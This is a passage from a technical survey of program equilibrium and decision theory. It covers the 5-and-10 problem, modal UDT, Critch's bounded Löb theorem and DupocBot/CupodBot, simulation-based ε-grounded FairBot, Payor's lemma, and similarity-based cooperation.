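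The argument assumes that the agent acts on a proof of S whenever one exists. An agent that acts on the first comparison it proves might find the correct one before the misleading one, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. Slepnev constructed an agent of this kind that takes the worse action even though its proof system is sound.

The agents in the chemical plant do not have this problem, because each acts only on a proof about the action it then takes. It arises only when an agent compares the action it takes with actions it does not take.

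### Can the agent avoid the false proof?

The earliest repair is the chicken rule. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take a particular action, and if so, takes that action immediately. *Issue with the 5 10 problem* gives the example of an agent that takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. PA also proves from the rules of the game that taking it yields $10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA could verify this, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. The drawback is that the agent, like FairBot, needs an oracle for what PA proves.

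According to a comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, researchers later found the chicken rule unnecessary and moved to provability logic. The result was modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Its rule is a formula of GL, so a computer can work out its choice the same way as for modal agents.

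Suppose modal UDT is choosing between the bills and tries the $5 first. Let F be the statement that it takes the $5. It first searches for a proof of "if F, I get $10". Since the agent gets $10 only by taking the other bill, this sentence is equivalent to ¬F. If the search fails, the agent tries "if I take the $10, I get $10", which is immediately provable in PA. So F ↔ □¬F, and the solution is □⊥, because □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. PA is consistent, so F is false and the agent takes the $10. Looking for the best outcome first has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent will not take some action is also a proof that the action leads to the best outcome.

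Modal UDT can still go wrong if the payoffs depend on what PA can prove. Suppose the $10 bill is worth $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, and the agent tries the $10 first. Let T be the statement that it takes the $10.

- At world 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes the $10. PA counts as inconsistent there, so the bill is worthless. At every higher world, this rules out a proof that taking the $10 yields $10.
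- At world 1, the agent next looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields $10. World 0 is the only world visible from there, and T is true at it. PA therefore counts as proving that the agent does not take the $5, which makes this "if" statement provable. The agent takes the $5.
- From world 2 on, neither bill provably yields $10. Only taking the $5 provably yields $5, so the agent takes it.

The actual agent therefore takes the $5, although the $10 bill is worth $10. Because T is equivalent to □⊥, PA again proves the misleading statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent had tried the $5 first, it would have taken the $10. Searching in PA+1 also solves this game, but the problem returns if the bill's value depends on the consistency of PA+1.

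A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests another rule, in which the agent finds the best lower bound it can prove on each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest bound. A proof that the $10 bill yields nothing cannot lower that action's bound, because the agent can also prove that taking the bill yields at least $10. The comment objects to a different fix, which leaves the agent's own code out of its proof system. That fix stops the agent from proving things about its own choice, but only by separating the agent from the world it reasons about.

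*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent reason about copies of itself. Each copy has the same code, except that at this decision it immediately takes one particular action. The agent then chooses the action of the copy that provably does best. The copy that takes the $10 really does take it, so the agent can prove that this copy gets $10 without reasoning from a false premise. But changing a single decision can give the wrong answer when the same decision occurs in more than one place, as with a driver who passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

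## Does proof-based cooperation hold when proofs must be short?

DupocBot(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of up to k symbols. It can check every candidate proof and then decide, so unlike FairBot it can run on a real computer. It is still unexploitable if its proof system is sound.

The argument for two FairBots does not show whether two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate. Let A be the statement that they do. Löb's theorem would apply if PA proved □A → A, but DupocBot(k) ignores proofs longer than k symbols, so its code guarantees only □_k A → A. This alone does not imply A, because for any fixed k PA proves □_k φ → φ for every statement φ, even 0 = 1. The copies cooperate only if A has a proof of at most k symbols. A proof that traces the program's run would be far too long, because the program may check every candidate proof of up to k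 symbols.

The copies cooperate if k is large enough, but most people expect them to defect. Each copy seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof that the first has found a proof, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them first gave a wrong answer or an invalid reason. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and that around 95% still expected defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

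### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved that proof-based cooperation can hold when proofs must be short. He used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) for all values of the number k at once, which makes its premise much harder to satisfy. For each k separately, PA can prove □_k(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, meaning that if 0 = 1 has a proof of length at most k, then 0 = 1. But a single proof covering every k would prove PA's consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

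The theorem applies to a proof system S that contains PA and can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. Let E(n) be the cost of checking a proof inside S. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove that it has one in at most E(n) symbols. Let f(k) be a computable limit on the length of proofs of p(k). Then:

*If S proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", there is a number K such that S proves "for every k > K, p(k)".*

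The limit f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be proportional to n in real theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. Critch and colleagues later state the condition as f(k) exceeding some positive multiple of log k. This is weaker than what the proof requires, but their results are unaffected because they use k or k/2 as the limit.

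The proof follows Löb's and counts symbols along the way. It uses three facts about length:

- A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ whose length is the sum of the two, plus a constant.
- If one proof covers every k, a proof for a particular k needs only about log k further symbols, mostly to write down k.
- If φ has a proof of n symbols, the statement that it has one has a proof of E(n) symbols.

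Suppose that f(k) = k and that E(n) is proportional to n. The limit inside the self-referring sentence L(k) can then be √k.

1. For every k, L(k) ↔ (□_√k L(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma. One proof covers all values of k, so the equivalence for a particular k has a proof of about log k symbols.
2. Suppose that L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. Combining it with line 1 gives a proof of □_√k L(k) → p(k) that is only slightly longer than √k.
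3. On the same supposition, □_√k L(k) has a proof of E(√k) symbols.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give a proof of p(k) with about √k + E(√k) + log k symbols. For large k, this is less than k.
5. By the premise □_k p(k) → p(k), p(k) is true.
6. Therefore □_√k L(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1 this is L(k), so S has proved L(k) for all large k in a single proof.
7. For a particular k, L(k) then has a proof of about log k symbols. For large k this is less than √k, so □_√k L(k) is true.
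8. Lines 6 and 7 give p(k) for all large k.

Line 7 requires the limit inside L(k) to be larger than log k, and line 4 requires it to stay below k even after adding the length that checking adds. The growth condition ensures that some limit meets both requirements. For example, if E(n) were 100n and k were 10¹², a limit of √k would be a million, far above log k, which is about 40 in base 2. E(√k) would be a hundred million, well below k.

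For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, and the premise follows directly from the program's definition. S therefore proves that the copies cooperate for every k above some K. The proof avoids the infinite regress by using one self-referential sentence. The general part of the proof has a fixed length, so raising the limit from 10¹² to 10²⁴ adds only a few dozen symbols, or a small multiple of that. Critch proves that K exists but does not calculate it.

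### Programs with different code

The two programs need not be copies or have the same limit. Critch calls a program with limit k "G-fair" if S proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. The extra G(ℓ) symbols are allowed because a proof about a program must specify that program. If the opponent's own limit is an arbitrary number with two million digits, a proof of a million symbols might be too short even to state that the opponent will cooperate.

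Any two G-fair programs cooperate once both limits exceed some threshold, provided that G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f satisfies the growth condition but grows more slowly than k. When E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be (log₂ k)², so G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². A program would then allow a little over six million extra symbols for an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code.

As with FairBot, the two programs may be written in different languages, but DupocBot(k) defects against a program that would in fact cooperate if its code is so complex that proving this takes more than k symbols. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards programs that others can understand.

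### Programs that do the opposite of what they seem to

CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, as their counterparts without a length limit do, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too. The mutual defection follows from the bounded theorem, with p(k) as the statement that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy.

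CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits within its limit of 10 characters. A limit of 10⁹ characters, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for such a proof.

Critch and colleagues also study programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. The table gives the outcome when each program plays a copy of itself and k is large.

| Program | Rule | Against its copy |
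|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperate if "my opponent cooperates" has a short proof | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defect if "my opponent defects" has a short proof | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" has a short proof | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect if "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" has a short proof | Both defect |

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each is willing to cooperate only if the other will. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the conditional, and that second proof makes both cooperate. If the first proof takes at most k/2 symbols, there is room for the extra lines, so the bounded theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

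The results also hold when a program can prove only that its opponent is likely to cooperate. Suppose a program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q is 0.99.

The "institution designs" of the 2022 paper's title are organizations that can read each other's rules. If two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate, with inspection records attached, might be self-fulfilling. Two organizations that cooperate only because they cannot predict each other might instead start to defect once they can read each other's rules. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions adopt policies like DupocBot's before making their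 rules readable. This is an analogy rather than an application of the theorem, which requires a reasoning process that can represent its own derivations and their length. The signed statement also relies on a simpler proof of Löb's theorem, in which the whole proof refers to itself, and Critch and colleagues only conjecture that such a proof exists.

That conjecture is the first of their ten open problems. Three others ask for the results of particular matches: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Two concern proof lengths, by asking for a version of the logic GL that keeps track of them and for an algorithm that calculates the limit each program needs. The remaining four are:

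- when a population that includes DupocBots comes to reward cooperation that is easy to verify;
- whether DupocBot can run on an ordinary computer;
- whether PrudentBot has a bounded version;
- how to build a bounded program for a game with a third action, more harmful than defection.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that, at least for large k, DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program's code gives the other program, but this symmetry doesn't prove the conjecture, because the swap leaves the proof system S unchanged. If S represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about one action may be slightly shorter than the matching proof about the other, so one search could succeed where the other fails.

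Duclaux and colleagues remove this difficulty by choosing a proof system in which the swap is exact. Their system S is PA with two new constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders, so swapping the constants turns axioms into axioms. Since the length of a proof is its number of symbols, swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another proof of exactly the same length.

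The swap must also turn each program's name into the name of its swapped version. An ordinary code number contains neither constant, so it would still refer to DupocBot after the swap. Duclaux and colleagues instead build each program's name from the two constants and a number that the program shares with its swapped version. The order of the constants determines which of the two programs is meant.

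The match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) then has only one possible outcome:

1. Swap the actions in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes DupocBot.
2. Each search succeeds after the swap exactly when it succeeded before, so each player now makes the opposite move.
3. The new match is the old one with the players listed in the other order. Whatever DupocBot does, CupodBot therefore does the opposite.
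4. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 at every k. DupocBot defects, but no proof of this fits within the limit, because DupocBot defects only after its own search fails. The argument settles the problem for this proof system, but not for systems that treat the two actions even slightly differently.

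Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, in a formalization of about 159,000 lines that took about two months. AI agents wrote most of it, but Lean checks every proof, so a reader needs to trust only Lean, a library of mathematical logic and ten definitions. About 96,000 lines prove that S can check its own proofs using proofs of limited length, which the 2022 paper had assumed. Their bound on E(n) is a polynomial of degree 16 rather than a multiple of n, but this is still enough for the bounded theorem.

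### A program that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. The 2022 paper includes an exercise, marked as easy, in which DIMCID instead cooperates with CooperateBot. That answer seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" ought to be false.

In classical logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" means the same as "I defect or my opponent defects". A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore yields a slightly longer proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does. This is the same kind of mistake as proving that a $10 bill is worthless from the fact that you don't take it. CIMCIC avoids this mistake. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove its conditional and make it cooperate,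 so no such proof exists if S is sound.

The result also answers the question about DupocBot and DIMCID. For large k, DIMCID defects. DupocBot therefore finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and defects too.

### Proving that a search has failed

Bounded proofs work well when a statement is true because someone proves it, but less well when it is true because a search fails. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, the search therefore fails and the program defects, but S cannot prove this in k symbols or fewer. Proving that a search has failed can thus take more symbols than the search allows.

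The limit on proof length matters when one program's move depends on another's failed search. CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DupocBot(k), so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) can cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit k, fails.

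Duclaux and colleagues relate this to the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. For each n, S can prove the statement by checking every candidate proof, but the resulting proof is enormously long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that every proof of it in S has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof with about n symbols exists. If DupocBot could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S would have such a proof for n close to k. Nine of the 78 pairings of their twelve programs depend on questions of this kind, and the Lean formalization gives the outcome in each case.

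The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC is among the nine. Both cooperate if CIMCIC proves its conditional. Otherwise CIMCIC defects, and CupodBot also defects if it can prove this with a short enough proof.

The same question arises for the bounded PrudentBot, whose two searches both have the limit k. This program is easy to write, and in that sense Duclaux and colleagues answer the 2022 question about whether it exists. But if failed searches have no short certificates, the program cannot prove within k symbols that DupocBot or its own copy defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against both, losing the cooperation that makes PrudentBot interesting. The original PrudentBot avoids this by running its second search in PA+1. The natural counterpart is to give the second search a larger limit. The first search would then have to show, within k symbols, that a possibly much longer proof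 exists, and it is not obvious that this can be done.

Whether the uncertain proofs fit within the limit seems to matter less for populations of programs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 random mixtures of eight programs under full transparency, with higher-scoring programs becoming more common over time. When the proofs were assumed not to fit, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they were assumed to fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation. This is evidence on the 2022 question about populations, but only for a small, hand-picked set of programs.

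### Can anyone run the search?

DupocBot as defined tries strings in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with k. The 2022 version uses an alphabet of 100 characters, which gives 10²⁰ strings of length 10. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Even a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. Duclaux and colleagues call running the searches "computationally impractical" and instead prove what the programs would do.

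The order of the search does not affect the theorem, however. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DupocBot finish in a fraction of a second if both try the proof of their own cooperation first. The researchers conjecture that a DupocBot that uses the heuristics of existing theorem provers could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer. A ready-made proof helps less as the two programs differ more, and how much variation a heuristic search could handle is part of the same open problem.

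The size of K is also unknown. Ignoring constant factors, the polynomial bound from the Lean formalization suggests that the general argument guarantees cooperation only for k above roughly 10³³, where k overtakes (log₂ k)¹⁶. The copies may well cooperate at far smaller limits, and a large limit is harmless when the search finds the right proof early.

A good search order helps much less when the opponent defects. DupocBot(k), as defined, defects only after checking every candidate proof and finding none that shows its opponent cooperates. It could stop early if it found a proof that its opponent will defect, since a sound system cannot also prove that the opponent will cooperate. This works against DefectBot, whose defection is easy to prove, but not against an opponent that defects only because its own search has failed.

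## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate without Löb's theorem?

Two programs that run each other and copy the result never reach a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this endless loop with a program now called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, such as 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and makes the same move. A strict PrudentBot defects against it.

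When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each program has a chance ε of cooperating without running its opponent, so the chain ends with probability 1. The program one level up copies that cooperation, as does every program above it, so both players cooperate. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. For ε = 1% this is 99, and the chance of 1,000 or more is about 1 in 23,000. Only one of the two players needs a positive ε, because the chain passes through both programs.

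Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round.

### How large can ε be?

Two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium only if ε is small enough. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q against ε-grounded FairBot. The opponent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, so it cooperates with probability q there too. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent gets on average

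3xq + 5x(1 − q) + (1 − x)(1 − q) = 1 + 4x − q − xq.

Substituting for x gives 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q², which equals 3 when q = 1. The slope there is 1 − 3ε, and it falls as q rises, so full cooperation is the best response exactly when ε is at most 1/3. Checking only the program that always defects would give the wrong limit of 1/2. When ε is 1/2, that program gets 3, but an opponent that cooperates half the time gets 3.125.

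A theorem in Oesterheld's 2022 note allows ε up to 2/3 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 4. The opponent's average payoff is then 1 + 3x − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, which does not fall as q rises if ε is at most 2/3. The limit is lower when a lone defector gets 5, because defecting against a cooperator then gains 2 instead of 1.

### What simulation costs

A larger ε makes the program faster but easier to exploit. At ε = 1/3, two copies need only two simulations on average, but DefectBot gets 2.33 against the program, which gets 0.67. At ε = 1%, DefectBot gets 1.04 and the program gets 0.99. Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot is therefore slightly exploitable.

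In the podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan calls the long chain of simulations wasteful, since the proof that two FairBots cooperate takes the same work every time. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognize two ε-grounded FairBots and skip the simulations. It would only need to draw the length of the chain at random, and since each step copies the cooperation of the step before it, the compiler could simply cooperate.

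The main advantage of simulation is that a program does not need to understand its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. But a simulation takes at least as long as the opponent does. Simulating DupocBot(k) against a program it will not cooperate with requires running its entire proof search.

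ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake when a capable opponent chose the program. Such an opponent might pick at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that checks for cooperation with that one, and so on. A player that meets CooperateBot might then be inside a simulation run by another program on the list. Against careless opponents, he expects that exploiting CooperateBots would usually pay. But it is hard to recognize one by simulation, because the relevant question is what the opponent would do if the program defected, and running the opponent shows only how it responds to the program as it is.

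### Three or more players

With three players, a program might simulate both opponents. Each simulation would then start two more with probability 1 − ε, and the number of simulations would usually grow without limit. If f is the chance that the process ends, then f = ε + (1 − ε)f², and for ε below 1/2 the relevant solution is f = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 1%, the process ends only about 1% of the time.

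In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each simulating one randomly chosen opponent and copying its action. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2 for itself, this works if ε is at most 1/3. This method fails in games where a player must punish one particular opponent. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only be punishing player 3, so player 1 cannot tell whom to punish.

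Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is its "time step". Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.03. The time step is 3, and the program does the following:

1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence that starts at 0.03. Their time step is 0, so they act immediately.
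2. It runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.9. Their time step is 1, so they look back at one round.
3. It runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.4, where they look back at two rounds.
4. It chooses its own move after seeing all three rounds.

Every simulation is at an earlier time step than the program that started it, so the process ends. Nothing in a simulated program's input shows that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. Many simulations are duplicates, and if the program stores their results instead of rerunning them, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε, provided that each program chooses its move reasonably quickly. Without stored results, the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

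If all the players receive the same random sequence, these programs can sustain nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, specifically those that give each player strictly more than its threat point. They can also coordinate their random choices. If each player has its own sequence, a program's simulations no longer predict its opponents' actual moves, and the programs cannot sustain some of these outcomes.

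Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, and up to two pirates can do this. Two pirates can prevent it by each hiring a lawyer, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, choosing its move using the random number that follows the first one below ε. Simulations never remove that number, so within any one program's simulations pirate 1 defects in every round or in none. Each of the other two pirates therefore has a 3/4 chance of seeing a defection and hiring a lawyer. Their random sequences differ, so these events are independent, and both pirates hire one with probability 9/16. If both do, pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, which averages 13. Its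 expected payoff is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, more than the 10 it gets by always cooperating. Other punishments don't work either.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this failure also applies to any programs that learn about their opponents only by running them. Without shared randomness, such programs cannot make cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates, provided that no program can punish others by refusing to finish. Programs that compare texts can make it one, by Tennenholtz's theorem. Simulation can achieve nearly all of Tennenholtz's outcomes in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Exactly which outcomes simulation can achieve in general is an open question.

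Simulating an opponent more than once can remove its incentive to cheat. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and either keeps it all or returns $4. If player 1 sends the money after one simulation in which player 2 returns the $4, player 2 can gain by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time. It then receives the money with probability 3/4 and keeps $3 of it on average, for an expected $2.25 instead of the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If player 1 requires two independent simulations in which player 2 returns the $4, the expected payoff falls to (3/4)² × $3, or about $1.69, and player 2 does best by always returning the $4. Player 1 can safely run player 2's program twice here because that program always returns the $4 and never runs player 1's.

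### Payor's lemma

Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate without Löb's theorem. In 2023 Andrew Critch published a lemma by James Payor in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*:

*If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.*

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out the proof. Assume that PA proves □(□x → x) → x. Then PA proves each of these lines:

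1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by condition 1.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof does not need the diagonal lemma, because the assumption about x already has the circular structure that Löb had to build into his sentence L. It also does not use condition 3, □x → □□x, so the lemma holds for notions of belief without positive introspection, for which Löb's theorem can fail.

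A program can use the lemma by cooperating exactly when it proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Let A be the statement that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. Then PA proves A ↔ □(□A → A), so A follows by Payor's lemma.

This program makes the same moves as FairBot. Let A now be the statement that it cooperates with some opponent, and B the statement that the opponent cooperates with it, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). B implies □A → B, so □B implies □(□A → B), and therefore A. Conversely, A is equivalent to a statement that begins with a box, so A implies □A by condition 3, and therefore □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. So A is equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule.

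The advantage of Payor's argument is therefore in the proof, not in how the program plays. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares Payor's argument with Löb's by counting the worlds one must visit before the assumption that the program defects leads to a contradiction. It counts two for Payor's and four for Löb's, and finds the shorter argument closer to how people think: "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done."

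A comment on that post proposes a corresponding PrudentBot, which would also have to prove "if there is a proof that I defect, my opponent defects" but would not need to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. However, PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against a defector, so the proposal has the same problem that led Barasz and colleagues to use PA+1.

Critch mainly uses the lemma for groups. Let E be the statement that Alice, Bob and Carol all cooperate, and let □E mean that each of their proof systems, which all extend PA, proves E. Each agent cooperates if their own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove □E → E, then everyone cooperates, so PA proves □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, PA proves E.

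*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* restates the argument by calling a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. If all members join any group they can prove trustworthy, they will cooperate. By Critch's count, this argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. In a group of three, each member could instead look for a proof that the other two will cooperate. This also works, but the proof has to follow what Alice can prove about what Bob can prove about Carol, and so on.

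An "if" statement with a false condition is true, so a member would also cooperate if it proved that E has no proof. This does not make the members self-destructive, a possibility raised in a comment on Critch's post. A proof that E has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system can prove its own consistency.

For proofs of limited length, a commenter on the post suggests that if the outer box allowed long proofs and the inner box only short ones, a short proof of the lemma's premise would yield a medium-length proof of x. The commenter does not work out the lengths. Until someone does, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is the better-established basis for programs that can run.

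### Cooperating with similar players

Proof search and simulation both require a player to have its opponent's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and others study players that see only a measure of how different they are from each other. A typical policy cooperates if the observed difference is at most some threshold and otherwise defects. CliqueBot is the extreme case, which defects if there is any difference.

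Suppose each player chooses a threshold between 0 and 1. Each then sees the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player, and cooperates if the total is at most its own threshold. If both choose 0.6, each cooperates 60% of the time and gets 2.44 on average. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.5, the distance becomes 0.1, so that player cooperates 40% of the time and the other 50%. The player who switched now gets 2.40 on average, which is less than before. If both start at 0.9, however, a player who moves to 0.8 raises its average payoff from 2.89 to 2.94. Thresholds up to 2/3 are stable and give each player up to about 2.56, so a noisy measure supports partial cooperation.

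The players do almost no computation and never see any code, but someone has to measure how much they differ, and the players have to trust the result. A program that defects while looking similar would exploit them, just as a misleading string of text fools a program that searches for that string.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead models similarity as a belief. A player considering a change of strategy expects each other player to make the same change with probability b. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperating and one considers cooperating only with probability q, it expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 − b) + bq. This is the formula for ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1 − b, so mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 2/3, which corresponds to ε being at most 1/3. However, the paper also constructs a symmetric two-player game that has no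 equilibrium under this belief for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

### Do the different kinds cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another if PrudentBot's threshold is at most 1 − ε. With the payoffs used here, each pair is also a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate without Löb's theorem. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This follows from the code of an opponent that either cooperates unconditionally or copies CIMCIC's move, so both programs cooperate.

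When ε-grounded FairBot plays against FairBot, a proof of cooperation does use Löb's theorem. Let B be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot. If B has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then also cooperates, whether or not it runs the simulation. PA therefore proves □B → B, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

These arguments require PA to reason about a program that acts at random, so Oesterheld treats the random choices as an endless string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof can then consider that case and the remaining case separately, without any general theory of probability.

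CliqueBot defects against all four programs, and they defect against it. A player that relies on a measure of similarity could do better, depending on what it compares. FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot have very different code, so a player that compares code would probably fail to cooperate with at least one of them. A player that compares behaviour would rate the two as similar, because they make nearly the same moves against most of the opponents discussed here.

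## What has research on cooperation among AI systems taken from this work?

Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways in which AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. They have widely used Tennenholtz's idea that players can submit programs that read each other, but have used Löb's theorem much less. Most of their experiments replace the search for proofs with a language model that judges the opponent's strategy, or with players that learn from their scores.

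### Conditional commitments

The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) groups the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem of commitment. Both players already know the payoffs, so understanding each other better would not help. Talking would not help either, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other says. But if one player can commit to cooperating exactly when the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

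The player needs a device that makes its promise binding. Dafoe and colleagues discuss reputation, contracts, trusted hardware and delegation to a third party, and cite Tennenholtz's 2004 work under delegation. A submitted program is also such a device, since the player cannot change it once the game has begun.

In this example only one player makes a promise, and the other then chooses freely. If both make the same promise, each one's move depends on the other's, which is the circularity that Löb's theorem resolves for two FairBots.

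Promises can also avoid the circularity by depending on other promises instead of actions. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each member US state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. A state can check whether others have made the promise by reading their laws, without predicting what they will do. Tennenholtz's programs do much the same when they compare each other's text.

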